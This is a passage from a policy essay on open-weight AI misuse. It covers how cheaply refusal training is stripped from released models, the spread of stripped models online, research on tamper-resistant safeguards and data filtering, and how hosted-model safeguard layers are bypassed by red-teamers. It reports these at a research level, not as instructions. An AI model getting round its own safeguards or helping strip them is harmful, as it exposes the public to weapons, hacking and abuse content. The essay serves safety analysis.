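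Hospitals and utilities have a much harder job. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI observes, in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't adapt that quickly. A hospital could probably require a second proof of identity at login within a few months. In the same time, it could probably move to keeping backups offline, so that it can restore its data without paying a ransom. Rewriting old software takes far longer. Bengio and colleagues describe how DARPA is funding tools to translate programs from C, a language prone to memory errors, into a safer one. Translation would remove that whole class of flaws, but there is an enormous amount of C code to translate.

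So many critical software flaws came to light in October 2026 that people began to speak of "Black October", and the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, takes this as a sign of "the system working", because more people are now finding and repairing flaws. He thinks GLM-5.3 has reached the level that caused alarm when Anthropic announced Mythos in April, but he had seen little public evidence of much change more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released. He adds that a flaw is only one part of an attack, since a criminal still has to get people to visit a malicious website. But Lambert says he isn't a security expert and is nervous about his prediction. A month or two is long enough to rule out an immediate collapse, but victims may not have noticed some intrusions yet.

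Biology is a good place for a check because an attacker eventually needs physical material. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and confirm who the customer is. These checks work whether the customer used a hosted model, an open-weight one or no AI at all. A single company could introduce them within the lag, but a determined buyer needs only one supplier that doesn't check. Closing that gap requires rules in many countries, which is likely to take years. Toner cites the screening rules in President Biden's executive order on AI as a model, though a later president can revoke an executive order.

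Identity checks on payments are the quickest of these defences to introduce. A company can decide this week that nobody may change a supplier's bank details without first calling the supplier on a number already on file. This needs no new technology and works even if an AI imitates a director's voice perfectly. Banks could also add software that learns what normal activity looks like and flags exceptions, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) recommends for card fraud, phishing and malicious DNA designs. That would take longer because a bank has to test the software and deal with the legitimate payments it stops. Identity checks, however, do little for victims of romance fraud, who intend to pay the account they are paying.

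### Harms that have no good defence

Critics of the adaptation view say that no preparation is good enough for some harms. One study cited by Bengio and colleagues suggests that attackers already have the advantage over defenders in biosecurity, and that AI may increase it. This fits Amodei's warning about weaponised viruses. Research on defences can add to the attackers' advantage when the resulting tools can also be used to attack. The spread of someone's sexual images is another such harm, because no remedy fully restores their privacy.

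Supporters of adaptation can reply that an imperfect defence is better than none if the capability is going to spread anyway. Early outbreak detection, stockpiles of protective equipment and factories that can quickly switch to a new vaccine wouldn't stop the first infections, but they could prevent many later ones. They would also be useful in a natural pandemic, so the money wouldn't be wasted if no attack came. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise presents resilience and incident response as especially important where prevention is difficult.

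This is a good argument against trying to withhold a capability forever, but a poor reason to publish a dangerous model now. If an adequate defence is five years away and the lag is six months, each extra month of withholding shortens the period of exposure by a month, even if nobody uses the time to prepare. Delay is therefore most useful where defences take longest to develop, as they probably do in biology. Toner supports limited efforts to delay the spread of particular capabilities, which is consistent with this. She also admits that adaptation might fail if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years.

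The time remaining in biology is hard to estimate. In 2025 Toner judged that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, after OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving meaningful help. UK AISI warns that its measurements of hacking ability can't be applied to other capabilities, so the lag in biology may be longer or shorter than 4 to 7 months.

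## How cheaply safeguards come off published weights

The case for withholding weights assumes that anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Companies that publish weights mostly concede this, so the dispute is over how hard removal is and how much it damages the model. If removal took a rare expert several months, or left the model much less capable, refusal training would still stop nearly everyone. If removal is quick and cheap and leaves the model nearly as capable, a developer deciding whether to publish should treat the model as if it had no refusal training.

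### Why the refusals come off and the knowledge stays

A general-purpose model gets most of its knowledge early in training, when it learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. Refusal training comes later, uses far less material and leaves that knowledge in place. The knowledge would be hard to delete without damaging the model, because answers to legitimate questions depend on it too.

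The refusals are therefore a thin layer of behaviour on top of the knowledge. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts how Andrew Arditi and colleagues discovered in 2024 that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request. Without that part, the models became much more willing to answer.

Removing a model's refusals costs little because the model doesn't have to learn anything new. Anthropic spent about $4,400 on the most expensive removal described below, less than 0.01% of a $100 million development budget. Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive changes to the weights, but few developers of large models rely on them yet.

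### What removal costs

In 2023 the researchers Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish spent less than $200 to remove the refusals from a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. Lack of skill was a bigger obstacle than the price, because most people who might want a model without refusals did not know how to train neural networks, as these researchers did.

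Removing a model's safeguards used to take time and deep expertise, but Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) describes how it became much easier and more popular within a few months. In May 2026 the Financial Times used free software to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than 10 minutes, without specialist hardware. The newspaper and Alice, an AI safety group, also found that stripped models responded to requests about biological weapons, malicious software and child exploitation, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). A stripped version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote stories describing child sexual abuse and code for stealing credit card details.

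The 10 minutes cover only the user's part of the work, because the software's developer had already done the difficult part. This is the right thing to measure when judging misuse, since every later user benefits from the developer's skill. The results are weaker evidence about weapons, because they show that the models answered, but not that the answers were correct or better than what a search engine would find. This doesn't matter for the abuse stories, because the text is itself the harmful product.

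The best open-weight models of late 2026 are far more capable and much larger than Llama 3.3, which came out in December 2024, and safeguards might be harder to remove from larger models. In September 2026 Anthropic published a test of removing them from one such model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which needs data-centre hardware to run. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers used about 2,200 chip-hours at roughly $2 an hour, or about $4,400. They estimated that a team that had done the job before would need about 600 chip-hours, or $1,200. A server with eight chips would take about eleven days to run 2,200 chip-hours and about three days to run 600.

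GLM-5.3 refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests before its safeguards were removed, and between 2% and 12% afterwards. In a separate simulated test, the stripped version complied in all 50 attempts, though that would be unsurprising even if its true refusal rate were a few per cent. A few remaining refusals protect very little, since a user who gets one can ask again.

Z.ai says it launched GLM-5.3 on August 14 but held back the weights for another two weeks to finish its safety evaluation and strengthen the model. This extra work did not keep people from removing the refusals, and modified versions appeared online within days of the weights' release.

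*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), the Anthropic study, reports that simple attacks on GLM-5.3's safeguards worked between 64% and 100% of the time, and that none of them succeeded against Claude with its safeguards on. The comparison fairly describes what an attacker faces, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's refusal training is better. Two of the three attacks need more control than Anthropic's service gives its customers, so nobody could try them on Claude. If someone stole Claude's weights, its refusals might be just as easy to remove.

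The 64% figure comes from a bypass that left the weights unchanged, so many users wouldn't need a copy of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed. Some models' refusals are weak from the start. CAISI found in July that the safeguards of the previous version, GLM-5.2, allowed it to help develop working attacks on software. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing in the British tests published in December. People who want help with hacking therefore don't need to remove refusals from some leading open-weight models, because those models have hardly any.

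Anthropic sells access to closed models and Z.ai is a cheap competitor, so Anthropic has an interest in showing that GLM-5.3 is unsafe. Vonk, who usually argues for running models on one's own computer, makes this point too. But the central result doesn't depend on Anthropic alone. Stokel-Walker found a version of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed, whose anonymous maker claims it refuses 7.5% of harmful requests, which is within the range Anthropic reported. The maker was advertising it, though, and may have used easier requests.

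### The supply of stripped models

Most people who want a model stripped of its safeguards can download one instead of making it. Michigan Public reports that Hugging Face listed about 600 models in 2024 under the most common label for stripped copies, and more than 6,000 by May 2026. Stokel-Walker counted more than 6,500 in July under that label and two similar ones.

These figures are good evidence of growth, but they don't reliably show the total because the count depends heavily on the search keywords. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a study in the journal Future Internet, had already found 8,608 relevant listings using a wider set of keywords. People also often upload the same model several times in different sizes and formats, so there are fewer distinct models than listings. The study also tested 20 representative modified models and found that they complied with unsafe requests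 substantially more often than the originals, which already complied with 19.2% of such requests on average.

Downloads would be a better guide to demand. The developer of one removal tool told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which others had downloaded 13 million times. The number of users must be much smaller, because one person can download the same model many times and automated systems do so constantly. Nobody knows how many of those users had a harmful purpose.

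The same developer said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. If so, any plan that relies on a delay between a model's release and the first copy without safeguards has almost no time to work.

Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. This rule depends on the maker's purpose, which removing refusals doesn't establish. In early October the site took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. In November, Stokel-Walker found that the same maker still had other models there with their refusals removed, including another version of GLM-5.3. He also found that other people were still openly promoting theirs for attacks. Hugging Face did not answer his questions about why it had removed one model and left the rest.

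Makers can easily satisfy a rule about how a model is advertised by changing the advertisement. A ban on all models with their safeguards removed would be clearer, but it would also exclude researchers, and makers could stop using the labels that Hugging Face relies on to find these models. Hugging Face could instead test how often each popular model refuses requests, but it would then have to decide what to do about original models that rarely refuse. Banning those would remove some of the most widely used models in the world.

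GitHub, where many programmers share code, draws a similar line. It told the Financial Times that it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks, but allows code that people could use to develop malicious software, because such code has educational value and helps the security community. Google called the removal of safeguards "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said it evaluates its models rigorously before launch.

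Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thinks giving everyone models without them is a separate problem. He is probably right about people who act on impulse or have little skill, though an organised group needs only one copy and can keep it.

### What a stripped model can still do

Removing safeguards can damage a model, as Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism concedes. A change meant to affect refusals can also disturb other behaviour, because a neural network's abilities are not stored separately.

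Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 answered science questions just as well after its safeguards were removed. This is the most relevant result so far because the model is large and recent, but short questions are an easy test to pass. Small losses matter more in long tasks. If a model completes each step of a 32-step attack 99% of the time, and a single failure ends the attempt, it will finish about 72% of its attempts. If removing safeguards lowers its reliability to 97% per step, a difference that a short test could easily miss, it will finish only about 38%. Real models can often correct their mistakes, so the true loss would probably be smaller.

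Even if removing safeguards made models much less capable on average, this would give limited protection, because the people who remove them can test the resulting models and discard the bad ones, and users can choose from thousands.

In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known flaw in Chrome's code in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April. A copy of GLM-5.3 stripped of its safeguards that kept only half of this ability would still succeed about once in 16 attempts, and a program can make hundreds of attempts on a private machine without attracting attention.

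### OpenAI's worst-case test

Removing refusals gives access to what a model can already do. An attacker with more skill and money might also train the model to do more. In August 2025, before publishing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how far such an attacker could get with it. This is the best-known attempt by a developer to measure the worst-case risks of its own release.

Wallace et al. trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and computer security. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), one aim of the test was to find out whether a malicious developer could bring the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, up to the company's threshold for high capability. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that a developer could not do so in either subject, even with OpenAI's own advanced training methods.

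The second question was whether the release would significantly improve the biological abilities available in open-weight models. OpenAI ran the same biology tests on other open-weight models, and on most tests at least one of them already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. Wallace et al. say these results contributed to the decision to publish.

The first answer is more useful because it doesn't depend on what other companies have released. Few attackers could train a model as well as OpenAI can, so its failure to reach the threshold is fairly strong evidence that a criminal would also have failed in 2025. It is weaker evidence about later years, because training methods improve and anyone can apply new ones to old weights. OpenAI also set the threshold itself and judged whether its own model had crossed it. The test wasn't meant to cover fraud or sexual images, which require much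 less capability.

The result also applies only to gpt-oss. GLM-5.3 appeared a year later and is far better at hacking, so the same test on it might well give the opposite result. Under Meta's policy, such a result could stop a release. According to a person close to the company, Meta doesn't release versions that it considers a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient ways to reduce the danger.

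Other developers have rarely gone as far as OpenAI, and as of July 2026 Hadley still knew of no full removal test. Moonshot did part of this in November, when it published hacking scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro trained with and without material about cyberattacks. The difference gives a rough idea of what an attacker might gain by training the model on that material, but Moonshot did not present it as a worst case. Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3 did measure removal, but it came from a competitor about a month after the weights were public, too late to affect the release.

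### The cost of running a stripped model

Someone has to pay only once to remove a model's safeguards, but every user has to pay for the computers that run it. For the largest models, running the model costs far more than removing the safeguards. Balston's estimate for renting the computers to run one leading open-weight model comes to at least $40,000 a month, at $1.30 to the pound. Removal at $4,400 would add about a tenth to the first month's bill, and nothing for someone who downloads a copy with the safeguards already removed. Doubling the cost of removal would therefore change very little.

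A lone attacker who wants to run such a model privately has to rent all of this equipment and will leave it idle most of the time. A company can share the equipment among its customers, because a computer running a large model can handle many requests at once and most customers use it for only a small part of the day. The table shows how the costs fall if a gang of ten or a company with 200 customers shares the equipment. These numbers of users are invented.

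| Who runs the model | Removal, paid once, per user | Rent per month, per user |
|---|---|---|
| One person who removes the refusals | $4,400 | $40,000 |
| One person who downloads a stripped copy | $0 | $40,000 |
| A gang of ten | $440 | $4,000 |
| A company with 200 customers | $22 | $200 |

Actual prices for hosted use can be even lower, because customers pay only for what they use. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, estimated that a full-length attack with GLM-5.2 would cost $46. In one of Anthropic's sessions, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. Vonk puts the cost at $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

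Individuals can't run a very large model privately, but they can still use it without safeguards if a company will run that version for them. Whether the company monitors its customers matters much more than the price of removing the safeguards. People can run smaller models on an ordinary computer, and those are good enough to write fraudulent messages or abusive text.

### Honest uses

Some people have good reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. A company testing its defences may need realistic fraud emails or malicious code that a hosted model refuses to write. Researchers who build filters need many harmful answers to check that the filters catch them. Scientists also study models without safeguards to learn how refusal works. Arditi, whose discovery made removal easier, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn" about whether such models should be available.

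One company runs a business hosting models with their safeguards removed, mainly for security testing. SC Media, a trade publication, reports that the company's co-founder wants defenders to "move as fast as possible" by imitating attackers. At the time of the report, the service let customers add their own restrictions and the company was working on ways to prevent violence, but it had not yet introduced strong identity checks. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, predicts that people will use such models to do harm.

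Identity checks would resolve much of this conflict, since a security firm can prove who it is and what work it has been hired to do. According to Fasano and colleagues, the defenders Anthropic selected for early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. This shows that vetted access to a hosted model can support large-scale defensive work. But a student or a small firm in a country the provider doesn't serve may never pass the vetting, and an open-weight model with its safeguards removed may be the only one available to them.

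### Tests that would settle the point

People can almost certainly remove refusals cheaply. It is much less clear how much ability the best copies without refusals keep, and how much an attacker could add. Developers could answer both questions by publishing the results of a removal test for each major release. They would report the time and money spent, how often the model refused before and after, and how well both versions did on the same dangerous tasks, including long ones. As part of the test, they would also try to train the model further, as OpenAI did in its own. Developers could publish these results without publishing the method.

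If large models with their safeguards removed failed at most long tasks, refusal training would deserve more credit than its critics give it. If they performed as well as the originals, a developer would have to decide whether to publish the weights based on what the model can do, regardless of what it refuses. Testing this would be most useful before publication, but an outside institute can run the test only if it can change the weights. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before its release through a service that Moonshot ran, so for a removal test, Moonshot would have had to give them the weights or run the test itself.

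## Whether safeguards can be built to survive tampering

Removing a model's refusals leaves its dangerous knowledge in place, so some researchers try to prevent the model from learning it by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Others try to train the model so that later changes to its weights won't bring the harmful behaviour back. If either approach worked well enough, a developer could publish a model that helps chemists and programmers but is of little use to someone making a weapon, and the choice between publishing and withholding a model would be less stark.

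Neither approach can make misuse impossible. Casper and colleagues accept that enough retraining on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. A good tamper-resistant safeguard therefore makes restoring a harmful ability so slow, expensive or difficult that few attackers manage it.

### Models that never learned the subject

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026), first posted in August 2025, is the best-known test of filtering training data. The researchers work mainly at EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, and at the UK AI Security Institute. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments). The models had the same design, but the researchers filtered the training data for only some of them. The stricter filter used a list of key terms to find suspicious documents and removed more than 8%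 of all documents. The milder filter added a small AI classifier, which kept some of the harmless documents that the list had flagged.

The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice biology questions that experts had written as a harmless stand-in for real weapons knowledge. On one version of the test, the filtered models did no better than guessing, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

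The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on biology text. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps (each a small adjustment of the weights) and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Retraining on unrelated, harmless text restored none of this knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly weakened the added safeguards.

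The filtered models still answered well when the researchers put a passage containing the missing information next to the question, and a model connected to a search engine could look for such passages. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's internal activity on the subject stopped the models from answering this way. But every defence the researchers tested failed when they combined retraining with supplied passages.

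It isn't clear how much this limit matters in practice. Human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their own field, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models, though they know of no direct test on large ones. If they are right, a filtered model with a search engine would still give worse advice than an unfiltered one. It could repeat what a paper says but might not detect an error or omitted step.

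Ten thousand steps is also less of an obstacle than it sounds, because anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more, as O'Brien and colleagues point out. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing needed to reverse the safeguard would cost less than $100. Removing GLM-5.3's refusals cost Anthropic more, but that model is far larger, so the two costs can't be used to judge which safeguard is stronger.

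An attacker may find it harder to get the right text than to pay for the computing. The stand-in questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble. This is a reasonable hope, but a filter removes documents that the developer had already collected, mostly from public sources, so an attacker can in principle collect them too and then share the retrained model.

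### Whether size helps the defender

The leading open-weight models are much larger than those tested in *Deep Ignorance*. No developer has published a comparable test on models that large, so researchers have looked for trends across smaller ones.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, which let them keep more of the useful text. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models. The largest filtered model was only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents was less effective, with a fraction of about 1/30.

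An attacker could teach the model medicine with far less effort than the figure of 7,000 suggests, because that figure measures how little medicine the model learned. Rathi and Radford needed 13 times as much text to restore the largest model's medical ability as they did for a model that had learned medicine and then had that knowledge removed after training, which is called unlearning. That is a real improvement, but unlearning is a weak baseline.

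Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models of up to 5 billion parameters. As an alternative to filtering, they also tried steering training material on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language into separate modules, small parts of the network that a developer can later delete. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the subject out, and a single training run produced every combination of modules. A developer could therefore sell the complete model to vetted customers as a hosted service and publish a version without the dangerous modules. The modules also worked better than filtering when the researchers labelled only half of the data by subject, which matters because nobody can label a large collection perfectly.

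Maiwald and colleagues reached a less encouraging result with protein language models, which are specialised for biology rather than general-purpose and learn from protein sequences as a chatbot learns from text. The researchers trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. As model size increased, these filtered models improved only about 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. Retraining on the missing sequences then restored nearly all of the lost ability for less than $80, even in the largest model. That price excludes the work of finding the sequences, but most are public.

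Restoring the ability did take more effort in larger models, and Maiwald and colleagues think this could become a serious obstacle to restoring it in much larger ones. Rathi and Radford's results are less hopeful. Their larger models needed less retraining as a share of the original training, while in the protein models that share grew. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of every size on the same amount of data, whereas Rathi and Radford gave larger models more. Neither trend is safe to extend to a model hundreds of times larger.

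The newest positive result combines filtering with active suppression. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text out of the training data and, at regular intervals during training, used some of the removed text to make the model worse at medicine. With a 1-billion-parameter model, an attacker needed 20 times as much medical text to restore its grasp of medical writing as after filtering alone. But that was only about 2.1 million tokens, or roughly 0.01% of the text used in the original training. On medical exam questions, the suppressed model still scored below the filtered one at the end of the longest attack.

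| Source | Largest model, in parameters | What the researchers left out | Retraining needed to restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biology related to weapons | Up to 300 million tokens, or under $100 of computing |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | Several technical subjects | Not measured; the models resisted about 0.5 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | Under $80 of computing |
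| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | 13 times as much text as after unlearning |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medicine | 2.1 million tokens, 20 times as much as after filtering alone |

The researchers used different tests and different definitions of recovery, so the rows can't be ranked against each other.

### Training a model to resist changes

Filtering has to happen before or during the main training run, by far the most expensive part of development. A developer who discovers a dangerous ability in a finished model would much rather fix that model than repeat the run. In some methods for doing this, the developer simulates tampering and adjusts the model until it keeps refusing. Other methods scramble the model's internal activity whenever a dangerous subject comes up, or try to delete its knowledge of the subject.

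Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TAMPERBENCH*, a standard set of tests for such defences, because earlier researchers had each used their own. They tested 21 open-weight models, mostly with up to 8 billion parameters, against nine kinds of tampering. Five of the models already had a published defence. A scoring program rated how fully and convincingly each model answered harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its general-knowledge test score, since a compliant but incompetent model is little use to a criminal.

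Every model's score rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. A few trials with models of 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results, so size alone did not protect them.

The TAR defence, which uses simulated tampering, held up best. It lowered the worst score by 0.12 compared with the same model undefended. But it also cut the model's general-knowledge score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before anyone had tampered with it, partly because the model stopped following the required answer format. Few people would choose a model with that loss for legitimate work. Another defence, CRL, did almost nothing against deliberate attacks but reduced the damage from harmless retraining. That could help a company avoid accidentally weakening a model's refusals when adapting it for customer service.

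Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences, including TAR and CRL, to three models, and none resisted all the attacks while preserving the model's abilities. The results depended heavily on the strength of the attack. After careful tuning, one defence cut a model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 under a weak attack but failed against the same kind of attack at full strength, so a developer who tested only the weak version would have wrongly concluded that the defence worked.

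Published defences have often failed later tests. Their inventors report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples or steps, but according to Casper and colleagues, the best result that outside testers have confirmed is several hundred steps. TamperBench covers only defences that make a model refuse, so its results do not apply to filtering.

Attempts to delete an ability from a finished model have done no better. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tested several methods for the AI company Reflection on models of up to 8 billion parameters. No method could at once remove an ability, keep it from returning and leave related skills intact. In one set of experiments, on removing the programming language Perl, broad changes to the network often damaged the model's ability to use another language, Bash, before they had removed enough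 Perl. Narrower changes removed Perl more cleanly, but after training on just eight examples, the models recovered at least half of what they had lost.

### Why resistance is hard to prove

A safeguard has to withstand every method of attack, but a test can cover only some of them. Even simple retraining involves many choices, including which text to use, how much of it to use and how large to make each adjustment to the model. A safeguard that withstands one combination of these choices may fail against another. If 2% of the possible combinations would defeat a safeguard, a tester who tries 40 at random has a 45% chance of missing all of them and declaring the safeguard sound. After the release, thousands of people can keep trying, including with methods invented since the developer ran the test, and the developer can't strengthen the copies they already have.

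The result also depends on how the tester looks for the missing ability. Proud and Fram edited models until they were much worse at completing a factual statement, but the models still picked out the correct fact when it appeared among several candidates. A tester who used only the completion test would have concluded that much of the knowledge was gone.

A mathematical proof of tamper resistance could in principle replace endless testing, but proving that a model contains no information about a subject doesn't show that a related ability would be slow to restore. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* by constructing a model that contained none of the relevant information by two mathematical measures, yet recovered the ability in a single training step. How quickly a model learns depends on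 both what it contains and how it responds to new examples. In their experiments, changing only the order of the training material could change how long recovery took.

Their extreme case rules out the simplest kind of guarantee, even though it is artificial and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* didn't recover in one step. A valid proof would also have to limit what happens during retraining, which the attacker controls. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) presents further impossibility results and suggests cryptography and changes to the network's design as more promising directions.

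### Rare knowledge and general skills

Filtering works best when a small, recognisable set of documents contains nearly everything a model could learn about a subject, as is the case in much of biology. A model can't work out the detailed properties of a particular virus from novels, recipes and news reports, so removing the specialist literature leaves a gap in its knowledge. Similarly, when Maiwald and colleagues left only some groups of viruses out of the protein models' training data, performance fell mainly on those groups. This also supports controlling access to the most dangerous biological data, since an attacker without it would have trouble filling the gap.

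Developers can also filter out too narrow a set of documents. Casper and colleagues conclude that the effects of filtering last longer when developers remove an entire scientific field than when they remove a niche topic within one. This may be because a model can reconstruct much of a niche topic from the neighbouring literature. However, removing a whole field takes more away from honest users. When Glarou and Jaggi suppressed a model's medical knowledge, its performance in biology fell more than in other subjects. Such a loss would matter to a hospital or vaccine laboratory, even though it might barely change the model's score on a test of general ability.

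Filtering also does little to control general behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts to help with advanced biology, but needs no special knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request. Some researchers have found that models trained without toxic text are easier to push into bad behaviour. Filtering would probably do little against fraud, because a model that can write a polite business letter has most of the skill needed to write a fraudulent one.

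Hacking is a harder case because it draws on ordinary programming skills. A developer can remove articles about hacking from the training data but can't remove all the code, bug reports and software manuals from which a model learns how programs fail. Consistent with this, Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking score fell only modestly when Moonshot left out material about cyberattacks.

Roland and colleagues confined cybersecurity to a removable module, but they measured how well the model predicted the text of research papers on the subject, not whether it could break into computer systems. They also warn that abilities that overlap heavily may be impossible to separate. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether offensive hacking can be separated from defensive security.

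### Problems that remain open

A review by Casper and colleagues lists 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. Its fairly favourable assessment of filtering isn't independent, because Stephen Casper also jointly led the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, but it describes the gaps frankly.

Developers need training-data filters that work in many languages and on images as well as text. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, so a few missed documents might teach them something a small model would not have learned. Nobody knows whether filters must become stricter as models grow, and researchers can't yet predict which dangerous abilities a model could develop from harmless material. Mistakes are also expensive, because a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter didn't work.

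The review found no safeguard that both stops a model from using dangerous information supplied by the user and survives tampering. It also questions whether any achievable resistance would be a meaningful barrier, since even thousands of steps of retraining may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. It is unknown how much the difficulty of obtaining suitable text would slow an attacker.

Some engineers would avoid the problem by releasing only part of a model. Users could run most of it on their own computers, while the developer kept the rest on a server and could still cut off access. But attackers can already reconstruct small hidden portions, and researchers don't know how much hiding a larger share would help. A developer could also publish the model in encrypted form and control the means of using it, but current methods work only for models with tens of millions of parameters. Casper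 and colleagues see these arrangements as possible steps towards a full release. Under either arrangement, users would lose much of the privacy and independence that people value in open weights.

### Results that would change the debate

The most informative experiment would be a *Deep Ignorance* test on a model as capable as GLM-5.3. A developer would train one version on data with dangerous biology filtered out and another without that filter, then give both to outside teams before publishing either. The teams would need skilled biologists, search tools, freedom to retrain the models and a realistic budget, perhaps $100,000 and three months. They would measure how much each version helped people with realistic tasks, because multiple-choice scores are a poor guide.

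If the filtered model remained far less helpful than the unfiltered one after all these attempts to restore the missing knowledge, and ordinary biologists still found it useful, the case for withholding its weights on biological grounds would be much weaker. The result would be more convincing if the cost of restoring the knowledge rose faster than the size of the model. If instead a team restored the ability in a week with public papers and a few thousand dollars, developers would have to treat filtering much like refusal training, as a safeguard that stops casual users.

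Even a clear success would protect society only if other developers used the same filter, since an attacker will choose the best unfiltered model available. Success in biology would also barely affect the dispute over hacking. To change that, someone would have to publish a model that writes and repairs software as well as its rivals but still can't carry out an attack after determined retraining, and no experiment so far has come close.

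## How well the safeguards of hosted models hold

No developer has shown that safeguards in published weights can survive a determined attacker, so people worried about misuse have reason to prefer hosted models. But keeping the weights private prevents misuse only as far as the provider's safeguards work, because a criminal who can get past them in ten minutes has little need of the weights. In tests of several leading models, getting past the safeguards took anywhere from minutes to many hours.

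### How the layers combine

A user who wants a hosted model's help with an attack may have to get past a filter on the request, the model's own refusal and a filter on the answer. Monitoring and bans limit repeated attempts by the same person, and vetting restricts who gets access. Bengio and colleagues compare these layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where harm gets through only if the holes line up.

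Combining safeguards can stop more harmful requests than any one of them alone. In a hypothetical case where the two filters and the refusal training each stop 90% of harmful requests, and each fails independently of the others, only one harmful request in 1,000 gets through (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Layers of safeguards rarely fail independently in practice, because an attacker skilled enough to get past one is more likely to get past the next. Suppose a tenth of harmful requests come from skilled attackers, and each layer misses 55% of their requests but only 5% of everyone else's. Each layer still stops 90% of harmful requests overall, since 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.10. But three such layers together miss 0.1 × 0.55³ + 0.9 × 0.05³, which is about 1.7%, or one in 60. That is about 17 times as many as if the layers failed independently (0.1³, or one in 1,000), and nearly all of them come from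 the skilled attackers, whom the provider most needs to stop.

Those attackers succeed on about 17% of their tries. If the tries are independent, an attacker who makes ten has an 84% chance of succeeding at least once. A provider that closes the account after three tries cuts this to 42%, if the attacker can't open another. Monitoring can therefore be valuable even if it never blocks an answer.

Layers of safeguards can also miss the same requests, because a developer who didn't foresee a kind of request has probably neither trained the model to refuse it nor built a filter for it.

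### How long a bypass takes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) works with leading developers to test their safeguards. Its experts act as attackers and look for a universal bypass, one that works across a range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says they had found one in every system they tested. The answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Because a universal bypass defeats all the layers of safeguards between the user and the answer, these results are direct evidence that the layers fail together.

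The effort needed to bypass safeguards had risen sharply, though. An expert needed 10 minutes to get around one leading model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. A novice would probably need far longer. This compares only two models, so it shows what a determined developer can achieve rather than how much the whole industry has improved.

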